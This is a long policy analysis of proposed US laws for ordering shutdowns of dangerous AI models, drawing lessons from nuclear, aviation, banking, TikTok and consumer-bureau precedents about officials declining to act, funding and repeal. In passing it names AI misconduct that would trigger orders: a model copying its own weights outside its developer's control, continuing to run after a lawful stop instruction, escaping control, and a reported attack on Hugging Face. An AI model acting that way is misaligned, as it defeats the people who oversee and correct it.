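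Industries often support a regulator that keeps the public confident in them. Airlines need passengers to believe that unsafe aircraft are grounded, and banks need depositors not to withdraw their money. After Peach Bottom, Zack Pate, who ran the nuclear industry's own safety institute, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". One accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. But this interest in public confidence protects the regulator's general power to stop operations better than it protects any particular order, as Boeing's telephone call shows. AI developers may also feel this interest less, because a catastrophe could hurt people who never chose to use a model.

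### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

The NRC had the legal protection that the FAA lacked. Title 42 of the U.S. Code protects its five members from removal without cause, sets five-year terms, and allows no more than three members from one party. On 13 June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029. The White House did not allege neglect or any other ground for removal that the statute allows, and Hanson said his removal was contrary to law.

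Three weeks earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, reorganise with fewer staff and decide reactor applications within 18 months. Supporters of the order thought the agency's caution had nearly stopped new construction. Some Democrats also wanted faster licensing, so the dispute was not simply about whether safety mattered.

Hanson's dismissal left four members. The chairman's term ended on 30 June, and the Senate returned him to his seat on 28 July, but another commissioner left a few days later. For most of the rest of the year, the NRC had exactly the three members it needed for a quorum. In September one of the remaining Democrats, Bradley Crowell, told a Senate hearing that the administration could fire him on any given day. The executive director for operations also left during 2025. Victor Stello had held that post when he ordered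 Peach Bottom shut.

The NRC's shutdown rule survived, and the agency amended it in March 2026 to account for a new type of reactor licence. Losing the commission's quorum would not necessarily have prevented an emergency order, because senior staff can issue one. But it could have made the order harder to lift, because the commissioners must approve a hearing officer's decision to end its immediate effect.

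There is no public evidence that the NRC has refused to close a dangerous reactor since Hanson left. But shutdown orders are so rare that outsiders might not notice for years if the agency became less willing to issue them. The clearer effect is that a commissioner who has watched a colleague lose his job without a stated reason may hesitate to close a reactor that the President wants running. The staff could hesitate too.

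### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Mine inspectors oversee more than 12,000 mines, so they can treat most closures as routine, and one mine's owner seldom has much influence in Washington. Only a few companies train frontier models, so almost any order would become a national dispute with a company that can reach the President. The FAA's groundings show that a regulator can still act against such a company, since the country has only one large maker of airliners. But both groundings came after hundreds of deaths. Peach Bottom is the only one of the three cases in which a regulator shut down an operation before anyone was hurt, and that regulator had decades of experience with reactors.

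AI has no equivalent of the methane reading, as the dispute over the June jailbreak showed. Until evaluators agree on how to interpret a result, officials will find it easier to dismiss a danger they would rather ignore, or to exaggerate one at a company they dislike.

A regulator can also see whether a company has obeyed an aviation or nuclear order, because an airliner is hard to hide and a reactor stays in one place. Copies of an AI model are much easier to hide, and an order cannot recall copies that other people already have. The case for acting early is therefore stronger in AI than in aviation, where the FAA could still ground every remaining aircraft after a crash.

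A shutdown can also hurt customers who depend on a model, a problem that bank law handles best. When the Comptroller closes an insured national bank under the U.S. Code's *§ 191. Appointment of receiver for a national bank*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes over as receiver. It often sells the deposits to another bank over a weekend, and insured customers can usually reach their money by the next business day. This makes it much easier for an official to close a bank, and a 1991 law sometimes requires regulators to act. No agency could take over a frontier model like this, and a hospital or software company that had built its systems on one might have no quick replacement. A shutdown law could require large developers to keep an older, tested model ready for essential customers, much as Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, although this would not help if the older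 model had the same flaw.

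## When officials decline to use the power

On 19 January 2025 it became illegal for Apple and Google to offer TikTok in their American app stores. Congress had passed the ban with large majorities, and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously two days earlier. By mid-February both companies were offering the app again, because President Trump had told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He kept enforcement suspended for a year. The 2026 shutdown bills would be even easier to ignore because a shutdown, unlike the TikTok ban, would need an official to order it.

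### The TikTok law

Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024, gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the US business. If ByteDance did not sell in time, nobody could distribute, update or host the app in the United States. Congress named TikTok in the Act, so no official had to decide that it was dangerous.

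A company that broke the law risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for every American who used the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, the President could postpone the ban once, by up to 90 days, but only if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way.

TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to protect the companies that kept it running. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and four more orders that year extended the suspension to 23 January 2026. He never made the certification, which Brookings thought would have been false.

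Apple and Google wanted more than an executive order before restoring TikTok. They kept it out of their stores until 13 February, by which time Attorney General Pam Bondi had sent written assurances, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*. She wrote again on 5 April to companies including Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In her letters, published in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she told each company that it had not broken the law and owed nothing. She also wrote that the law, properly read, did not intrude on the President's core powers over national security, a reading that in effect let him suspend it.

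In the letters to Apple and Google, Bondi also wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them. Techdirt's *Don't Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed, And SCOTUS Upheld* notes that the companies might have wanted this because a new president's Attorney General could otherwise still prosecute them. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so the government could sue over a February 2025 violation until February 2030, a year into the next presidency. Lawfare called the breadth of the letters' claims astonishing, and no court has decided whether one Attorney General can bind the next this way. Even if the letters are not binding, the companies would argue that the government may not punish them for something it approved in writing, a defence judges have sometimes accepted.

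A large penalty has some deterrent effect even when nobody is enforcing it, if a later administration still could. A shutdown law could therefore give the government ten years to seek penalties and forbid officials to waive them in advance.

Trump approved a plan for a sale on 25 September 2025, and it closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last suspension of enforcement ran out. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. The new company would still use ByteDance's recommendation algorithm, reportedly under licence. The law forbids the two sides to cooperate on such an algorithm, but it also lets the President decide whether a sale is good enough. The law's supporters can fairly say that it eventually produced a sale, though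 a year's delay could be disastrous with a dangerous AI model.

### Why no court forced enforcement

Only the Attorney General could enforce the ban, and Bondi's letters promised that the department would go to court to protect that exclusive authority. Anyone else who wanted enforcement had to sue the government for its inaction, which the Supreme Court has made very hard.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where to use its limited staff and which cases it can win, and that judges are badly placed to make those decisions. It said review might be available if Congress had written guidelines on when the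 agency must enforce. It also left open whether judges could intervene against a policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal responsibilities.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservationists complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land it had a duty to preserve. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency only to take a specific step that the law requires, and that a general duty to preserve land was too broad. If a law sets a deadline for a decision and leaves its content to the agency, a judge can order the agency to decide but cannot choose the outcome.

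The third obstacle is finding someone with the right to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged guidelines that told immigration officers to arrest fewer people than a statute seemed to require. The statute used the word "shall", and the trial judge found that the policy cost the states money. Eight justices still ruled against the states. Five of them reasoned that people ordinarily have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. They said the result might differ if the executive wholly abandoned its duties, or if Congress expressly let a defined group of injured people sue, though they did not say that such a law would be constitutional.

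Trump's TikTok orders came closer to wholesale abandonment than most policies do, because they suspended the main ban for everyone. But a plaintiff would still have needed a concrete injury. Members of Congress generally cannot sue just because the executive ignores a law they voted for. Tony Tan, who obtained the Bondi letters through a records request, argued that Google's decision exposed its parent company's shareholders to penalties, according to PhoneArena's *Apple, T-Mobile and Google face billions in civil penalties over TikTok*. That complaint is about the risk a company took, and it gives nobody a clear right to make the government prosecute. Rival video services probably had the best claim, since they competed with TikTok for advertising. But Google owns one of the largest, YouTube, and the others presumably saw little to gain from fighting the President.

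### What the two bills let a Secretary ignore

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security "may order" a company to act after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary could confirm that a model had escaped its developer's control and still do nothing, and under *Heckler* a court would almost certainly refuse to review that choice. The Secretary could also decline to make a determination at all. Congress would get a report only after an order, and only the company that received the order could appeal.

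An unwilling Secretary might not even receive incident reports. The bill requires the Secretary to issue a rule within 90 days that makes companies report incidents and keep a working means of shutdown. If the Secretary never issued the rule, companies would have neither duty. Under *Norton*, a judge could compel the Secretary to issue it because it is a specific step with a deadline, but someone with a concrete injury would have to sue, and the case could take years. Drafters can avoid this risk by putting both duties in the statute.

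The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an independent verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, "for consideration of an emergency order". It would not require the Secretary to reply, investigate or record a decision. The half-yearly report to Congress would have to cover orders, hearings and lawsuits, but the bill does not mention referrals that the Secretary turned down.

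Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that there is a danger, and the Secretary receives the referral by 4 March but does not act on it. If the finding contradicts the verifier's earlier assessment, the verifier must also send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, stating whether the danger is imminent. The developer then has three weeks to send the Under Secretary its response. Nobody has to publish any of these documents. The public might first learn of the danger from the verifier's next regular assessment, which could be six months away, and the developer would have another 30 days to publish a redacted version.

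State attorneys general might find out sooner, because the bill lets them opt in to receive referrals. But they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an unwilling administration could try to keep them out by writing none.

A verifier may also hesitate to make an unwelcome referral, since the developer hires it and the Under Secretary can revoke its licence. The bill partly counters this, because a verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

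### Reasons and deadlines

The mildest remedy is to make the Secretary explain any refusal to act. The FRONTIER Act could require a written answer to every referral within, say, five days, with a copy to the congressional committees that already receive copies of orders. Courts can enforce a duty like this. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a candidate who had lost a union election wanted the Labor Secretary to sue to overturn the result. Under the statute, the Secretary "shall" sue after finding probable cause to believe there has been a violation. The Supreme Court required the Secretary to give reasons for refusing and let judges check whether those reasons were rational.

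A requirement to give reasons would not constrain a Secretary who thinks AI risk is a hoax and is happy to say so in writing. It would do more if the law limited which reasons count. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it thought regulation might weaken the President's position in foreign negotiations. The Supreme Court rejected that reason because the Clean Air Act did not make it relevant to the decision. An AI law could let the Secretary decline a referral only on the grounds that the evidence is inadequate or that a lesser measure would contain the danger. A Secretary whose real concern was the company's share price would then have to give a false reason, and the department's evaluators might well know it was false.

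A deadline requires the Secretary to answer a referral, but a lawsuit over a missed deadline can easily outlast the emergency. The law can instead specify what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes, and barred companies from burying any waste that still had no standard by May 1990. Industry therefore had good reason to want the standards, and the agency met that final deadline.

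An AI law could similarly put a provisional order into effect if the Secretary did not answer a referral within five days. The law should require the Under Secretary to confirm the referral first, so that a private verifier does not exercise government power. The Secretary could still prevent the order by answering "no" before the deadline.

### A duty to act, and the bank law of 1991

Congress could go further and replace "may" with "shall". After *United States v. Texas*, "shall" might not give anyone the right to sue, but most officials obey a clear command. Even then, an official who does not want to act can avoid making the finding that triggers the duty.

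The Clean Air Act requires limits on vehicle emissions once the EPA finds that a pollutant endangers public health or welfare. After the 2007 ruling, the agency emailed the White House a finding on greenhouse gases, but officials there declined to open the message. The EPA made the finding in 2009 under a new administration and withdrew it in February 2026 under President Trump.

Bank regulators have less room to do this, because the law ties their duties to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Congress introduced this system, called "prompt corrective action", in 1991. It was responding to the 1980s, when regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope of recovery, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. A bank whose capital falls below the minimum must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its capital keeps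 falling, the regulator has to impose harsher measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers. Once tangible capital drops to 2% of assets, the regulator has 90 days to close the bank or take it over, unless it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation record why another course would be better.

The financial crisis was the system's hardest test. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that use of the system had grown tenfold since 2008. Every bank that entered it because of low capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never entered the system. In total, bank failures from 2008 to 2013 cost the fund more than $70 billion.

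Regulators had mostly done what the law required. The inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer found in September 2011 that regulators had promptly closed banks in the lowest capital category. But capital usually falls only after loans have gone bad, so the duty to act came too late to prevent large losses. Regulators told the inspectors general that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. It probably also kept some insolvent banks from making desperate bets with insured deposits.

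In May 2008 an official at the Office of Thrift Supervision got around the trigger by letting IndyMac, a California savings bank, count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper. It failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was also in the top category shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, without any backdating, because the capital measure left out most of the losses on its bonds.

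Compulsory action takes away officials' judgement, and this bank evidence suggests that this would do more harm than good for AI. Accountants calculate bank capital every quarter under common rules, yet it was still a poor warning sign. Evaluators have no comparable figure for a model's danger. A law requiring the suspension of every model that scored above a certain mark on a test of biological knowledge would stop models with excellent safeguards and miss dangers the test did not cover. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models to score just below the mark.

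The objection is weaker for events that people can verify after they happen. If a model has copied its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control, or kept running after a lawful instruction to stop, people can tell that something has gone badly wrong without predicting anything. A law could require at least a short provisional order in those cases, and only a decision with reasons for predicted dangers. The bank law's exception is also worth copying, because it lets regulators depart from the rule if two agencies record their reasons.

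### Letting others enforce the law

Congress could also let others sue when the government does not. *United States v. Texas* would be an obstacle if they sued to make the Secretary issue an order. A company that a model had already attacked, as happened to Hugging Face, would have a concrete injury, but to get an injunction it would normally have to show that another attack was likely.

It is easier to sue the developer directly. Under the Clean Water Act, people who use a polluted river can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. But such a suit requires a violation, and neither shutdown bill makes it illegal to run a dangerous model until the Secretary has issued an order. Drafters who want outsiders to be able to sue without waiting for an order would have to ban some conduct outright, such as continuing to run a model known to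 have escaped its developer's control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who have opted in can sue over its transparency and verification duties, but only the US Attorney General can enforce an emergency order. If a developer defied an order, a friendly Attorney General could send it the kind of letter Apple received about TikTok. Such a letter would protect the developer much less if states could enforce emergency orders too.

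The bill's existing provisions for state lawsuits also need amending. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case must pause, and it resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A US Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could sue it, settle cheaply and argue that the settlement had ended the state's case too.

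### No release without approval

If a developer needs approval before releasing a model, an official who does nothing blocks the release. The Senate bill closest to such a requirement is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could release such a model without taking part and supplying whatever the Energy Secretary requested for the programme, which could include code, training data and weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the two shutdown bills set no minimum penalty for defying an order.

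Accounts of the bill differ on whether developers would need approval. Reason (2025) reported that they would have to submit information for "testing and approval", and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also described approvals before sale. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which supports the bill, describes a duty to disclose information before release. The bill's text fits MIRI's description better. The developer would receive a report on the tests but would not have to pass them, so a model that performed badly could still go on sale immediately. If an Energy Secretary who disliked the law requested no information, developers would comply without supplying any.

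To create a real approval requirement, the bill would have to bar release until the Secretary had found in writing that the model met a safety standard. Congress made a similar change to chemicals law in 2016. Under a 1976 act, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency intervened. The 2016 change required the agency to decide on each chemical before production could start. The backlog reached about 600 cases in early 2017, and the new Trump administration announced that August that it had cleared them. The change forced the agency to decide, but each administration could still choose how strict to be.

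An approval requirement can also do a lot of damage if officials administer it badly. An understaffed office would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones, and an official could punish a critic by leaving their application unanswered. A deadline would help, but if a missed deadline counted as approval, an unwilling official could again defeat the law by doing nothing. It would be safer to treat a missed deadline as a refusal and let the developer ask a court to order a prompt decision.

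Neither version would cover models that a company uses only internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. OpenAI could still have run the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach, although the duty to take part in testing would apply from the start of training.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban some systems whether or not an official found them dangerous. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar announced the proposal on 3 September 2026, and WLRN still listed it among bills awaiting formal introduction in mid-September.

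Someone would still have to decide whether a particular system met the definition. A developer would argue that its model was worse than people at many things, and a sympathetic prosecutor could accept that argument and not bring a case. Congress avoided this problem with TikTok by naming the app, but it cannot name a system that does not exist yet.

The proposal's other main part may be harder to neutralise. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules. If a president refused to set up the regulator, the pause would continue, so AI companies would have a strong reason to want the regulator in place. The president could respond by appointing a regulator who wrote very permissive rules, or by telling the Justice Department to ignore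 the pause. In the second case, developers would be spending billions of dollars on training runs for which a later Attorney General might prosecute them, and they would probably want the kind of written promise that Apple and Google received.

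## Keeping the law, its coverage and its budget in place

Congress cannot stop a later Congress from repealing a shutdown law. Repeal is difficult, but opponents have easier ways to weaken the law, including some that need only a simple majority in the Senate and others that need no vote.

### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court repeated the old rule that a later Congress is free to repeal or change any earlier statute. If a shutdown law said that only a two-thirds vote could repeal it, a later Congress could still repeal the whole law, including that clause, by a simple majority.

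In 2010 Congress tried to make a new board hard to abolish. The Affordable Care Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of 15 experts whose plans for limiting Medicare spending would take effect unless Congress substituted its own. Under the Act, Congress could abolish the board only by a special resolution in 2017, supported by three-fifths of all members of each chamber, which is 261 votes in the House. No president appointed anyone to the board. In February 2018 Congress abolished it through an ordinary budget law, which passed the House by 240 votes to 186.

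In practice, a statute is hard to repeal because the repeal must clear the same obstacles as any other bill. It must pass both chambers, survive a possible veto and overcome the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block a bill by refusing to end debate.

The filibuster is the least secure of these obstacles because it is only a Senate rule, which a simple majority can change. Democrats did so in 2013 for most nominations, and Republicans did so in 2017 for Supreme Court nominations. Opponents of a law can also put its repeal into a bill that the Senate badly wants to pass. The board's repeal was part of a law that kept the government open, and 71 senators voted for it. Forty-one senators who would block a separate repeal of a shutdown power might not hold up the federal budget to save that power.

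### The votes after November 2026

Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last two seats depend on runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats also won 56 Senate seats (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*). The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

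| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning both runoffs would reduce the shortfall from 30 to 28. Even a landslide rarely produces the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Democrats last held more than 290 House seats in the late 1970s, according to *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026).

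Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Congress overrode only one of his first-term vetoes, on 1 January 2021, and it was of the annual defence bill. That is a good bill to add a shutdown power to because members of both parties want it to pass. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were already trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's version.

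Suppose Congress enacts a shutdown power in 2027, and a Republican president who wants to repeal it takes office in January 2029. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and Republicans will start the 2027 Congress with 44 senators. They would have to gain 16 seats in 2028 to end debate by themselves, when only about a third of the Senate is up for election. If they gained seven, for a bare majority of 51, they would still need the votes of nine Democrats.

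Democrats could abolish the filibuster in 2027 and pass the law with 51 votes, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto. A later majority of 51 could then repeal the law, so gaining four votes this way would be a bad choice for anyone who wants the power to last.

### What happened to earlier agencies and laws

Political scientists once thought government agencies were almost permanent. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, but its method missed every agency created and abolished between those years.

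David Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following, from the start, US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. About 62% had ended by 1997. Political turnover was one of the main causes, and agencies were more likely to end once opponents of the people who created them took power. When an agency ended, another sometimes took over its work.

Lewis later found that agencies with more insulation from the President tended to last longer. Copying their design might not make another agency last as long, because Congress may have insulated the agencies that already had the strongest support, and those might have lasted anyway. *Trump v. Slaughter* has also removed much of the insulation he measured.

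*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked the federal domestic spending programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and recorded when Congress cut or ended them. Programmes were more at risk when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. A shutdown power could be more vulnerable than these programmes, because people who receive money from a programme notice when it stops, while most of the people a shutdown power protects will never know they were protected.

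Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) examined how long major laws last before Congress amends them. It found that political conditions at the time of enactment still mattered years later, and that laws passed under divided government tended to be amended sooner. Any shutdown law passed in 2027 or 2028 would be passed under divided government. Because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, this finding is a reason to expect that such a law would be changed, but not that it would be defeated.

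All three studies measure events that leave a record, such as the end of an agency, a budget cut or an amendment. An agency whose staff had been ordered not to work would count as still existing in Lewis's data.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and tried to protect its budget by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills. The bureau's director asks the Fed for what the bureau needs, up to a cap that was originally 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to two in May 2024.

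President Trump dismissed the director on 1 February 2025, as *Seila Law* allowed. Two days later the acting director, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, told staff to stop most of their work. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting director on 7 February. He ordered staff to stop supervision and investigations, closed the headquarters and told employees not to do any work. He also told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, because it already had about $712 million.

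The drafters had protected the bureau's money from Congress, but the director still had to request it. An AI law could remove that step by making the payment automatic on a fixed date each quarter.

The employees' union and several other groups sued. On 28 March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the bureau to keep its staff and resume the work the law requires. An appeals panel loosened the order in April to allow some dismissals, and within a week the bureau sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Jackson blocked the dismissals the next day. In August the panel ruled two to one for the government, holding that the employees had to use the civil-service complaints process and that the other plaintiffs had not identified a final decision that a court could review. The full appeals court set that ruling aside in December 2025 and reheard the case in February 2026.

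Jackson's order worked better than most attempts to get a court to prevent inaction, partly because the bureau's statute lists offices it must have and tasks it must perform. She could compare what was left of the bureau with that list. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary some duties of this kind, such as reviewing every incident report from a developer, but it gives the Secretary almost none related to shutdown orders, except reporting to Congress.

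Congress then lowered the funding cap from 12% to 6.5% in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which reduced the maximum for that year from about $823 million to about $446 million. Republicans passed the law through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that cannot be filibustered, and the Vice President broke a 50–50 tie. They had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this did not qualify for the procedure.

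A future Senate majority of 51 could do the same to an AI office with a guaranteed income. It could not easily use reconciliation to repeal the power to issue orders, because reconciliation is only for provisions that are mainly about the budget. But it could leave very little money for the staff who decide when an order is needed.

In November 2025 the Justice Department found another argument for stopping the bureau's funding. The statute says the money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department read as profits. The Fed had been making losses since 2022, so the department concluded that there was nothing to draw on. No one had used this reading to stop the bureau's funding during the earlier years of losses. Jackson rejected it on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million. Drafters should define the terms of a funding clause so that officials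 hostile to the agency have little room to reinterpret them.

### Paying for an AI office

Neither shutdown bill authorises any money. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. It does not let the office charge for reviewing incident reports, licensing verifiers or preparing the evidence for a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act authorises no fees and would give its duties to CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, on top of the agency's existing work.

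In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published an earlier version as a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have put the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre into law. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The centre could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers, and paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills for different committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act without the money, so Congress could pass the shutdown power and never fund the office.

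Even the June draft's authorisation did not guarantee funding, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend a sum. The money comes from a separate appropriation, normally made every year, and Congress can appropriate much less than it authorised, or nothing. Congress can also fund an office with no authorised amount, so the new office could still receive money even though the FRONTIER Act doesn't specify a sum. But it would have to compete with the weather service and the census for money within Commerce's budget.

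Annual appropriations give opponents several ways to disable a law:

- **A spending ban.** Federal law lets people who have lost the right to own a gun apply to have it restored. Since 1992, Congress has forbidden the federal firearms agency to spend money on individuals' applications. The right to apply stayed in the statute for decades with nobody paid to read the forms.
- **A cancellation.** The President can ask Congress to take back money it has already approved, and the Senate can agree by a simple majority. In July 2025 it cancelled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting this way, by 51 votes to 48.
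- **Running out the clock.** In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it while the case continued.
- **A funding lapse.** When Congress misses its deadline, most staff without emergency duties have to stop work. Before the lapse of October 2025, CISA planned to keep only about 35% of its people working, after a year in which it had already lost roughly a third of its workforce.

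Drafters can reduce most of these risks. They can make the office's money available until it is spent, so that it does not expire in September. They can also state in the law that AI evaluators protect human life, which would help keep the evaluators at work during a funding lapse.

Fees would protect the office's budget better, provided the office could spend them without an annual vote. The Comptroller of the Currency funds bank supervision this way, by charging the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers nearly all its costs from the industry, but Congress still has to approve its budget each year, so the fees save taxpayers money without giving the commission much independence. The fees would be small for AI companies. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion could cover the June draft's entire $100 million with about 0.15% of that revenue.

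One drawback of funding the office through fees is that only a few companies would pay them. An office that got a third of its budget from one developer might hesitate to shut down that developer's main product. Basing each fee on past revenue would help, because the payment would not fall as soon as an order took effect. Another drawback is that Congress would lose a means of restraining an office that misused its power.

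### Changing who the law covers

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update which companies and technology are covered every year, starting within 90 days of enactment. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that matters for national security, what the technology can do, and any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. The bill sets no minimum coverage, so a new administration could raise the computing-cost threshold from $100 million to $10 billion in its first year. It would have to take public comments and give reasons. A court could reject bad reasons, but only if someone with the right to sue brought a case.

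Coverage might also shrink without any new rule. The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it "would exceed" $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing. If "prevailing" means today's price, rather than the price when the company trained the model, a model drops out of the law as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell 30% a year, computing priced at $150 million would be priced at about $74 million two years later, and the law would no longer cover the model even though it was no less dangerous. Fixing the price at the date of training would prevent this.

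Congress could cancel the rules too. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a simple majority in each chamber can overturn a recent agency rule with the President's signature, and the filibuster does not apply. The agency then cannot issue a "substantially the same" rule without new legislation. After Trump first took office, Republicans used this law to cancel 16 rules. If an administration finished the AI Kill Switch Act's rules on incident reporting and off switches shortly before losing an election, the next President and Congress could cancel them this way. The statute would still allow the government to issue an order, but companies might have no working off switch to carry it out.

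The FRONTIER Act sets tighter limits on officials by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication. Every two years the Under Secretary must publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. The bill does not require anyone to consider whether a threshold has become too high.

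A threshold based on computing will probably become outdated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range: five to 14 months). If that pace continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with an eighth of the computing after two years, and with one sixty-fourth, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, after a four-year presidential term. The law would still cover the largest new models because developers keep using more computing. But smaller companies could build systems as capable as the ones that worried Congress in 2026 without coming under the law.

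Changes of government make the one-way rule worse. If one administration raises the threshold tenfold, the next might try to reverse the increase and return to the number in the statute, but developers would argue that the bill authorises only increases. An administration could therefore make a lasting cut in coverage on its own, but might need 60 votes in the Senate to expand it.

The sponsors' reason for this design is understandable, since companies fear an official who can extend the law to thousands of small developers. Congress could address both fears by letting the Under Secretary move the threshold up or down within a fixed range. It could also let the Secretary add an individual model below the threshold on written evidence that it is as capable as a covered one.

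### Sunsets

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Opponents can therefore end the law by preventing a renewal vote, whereas they would normally have to win a vote to repeal it.

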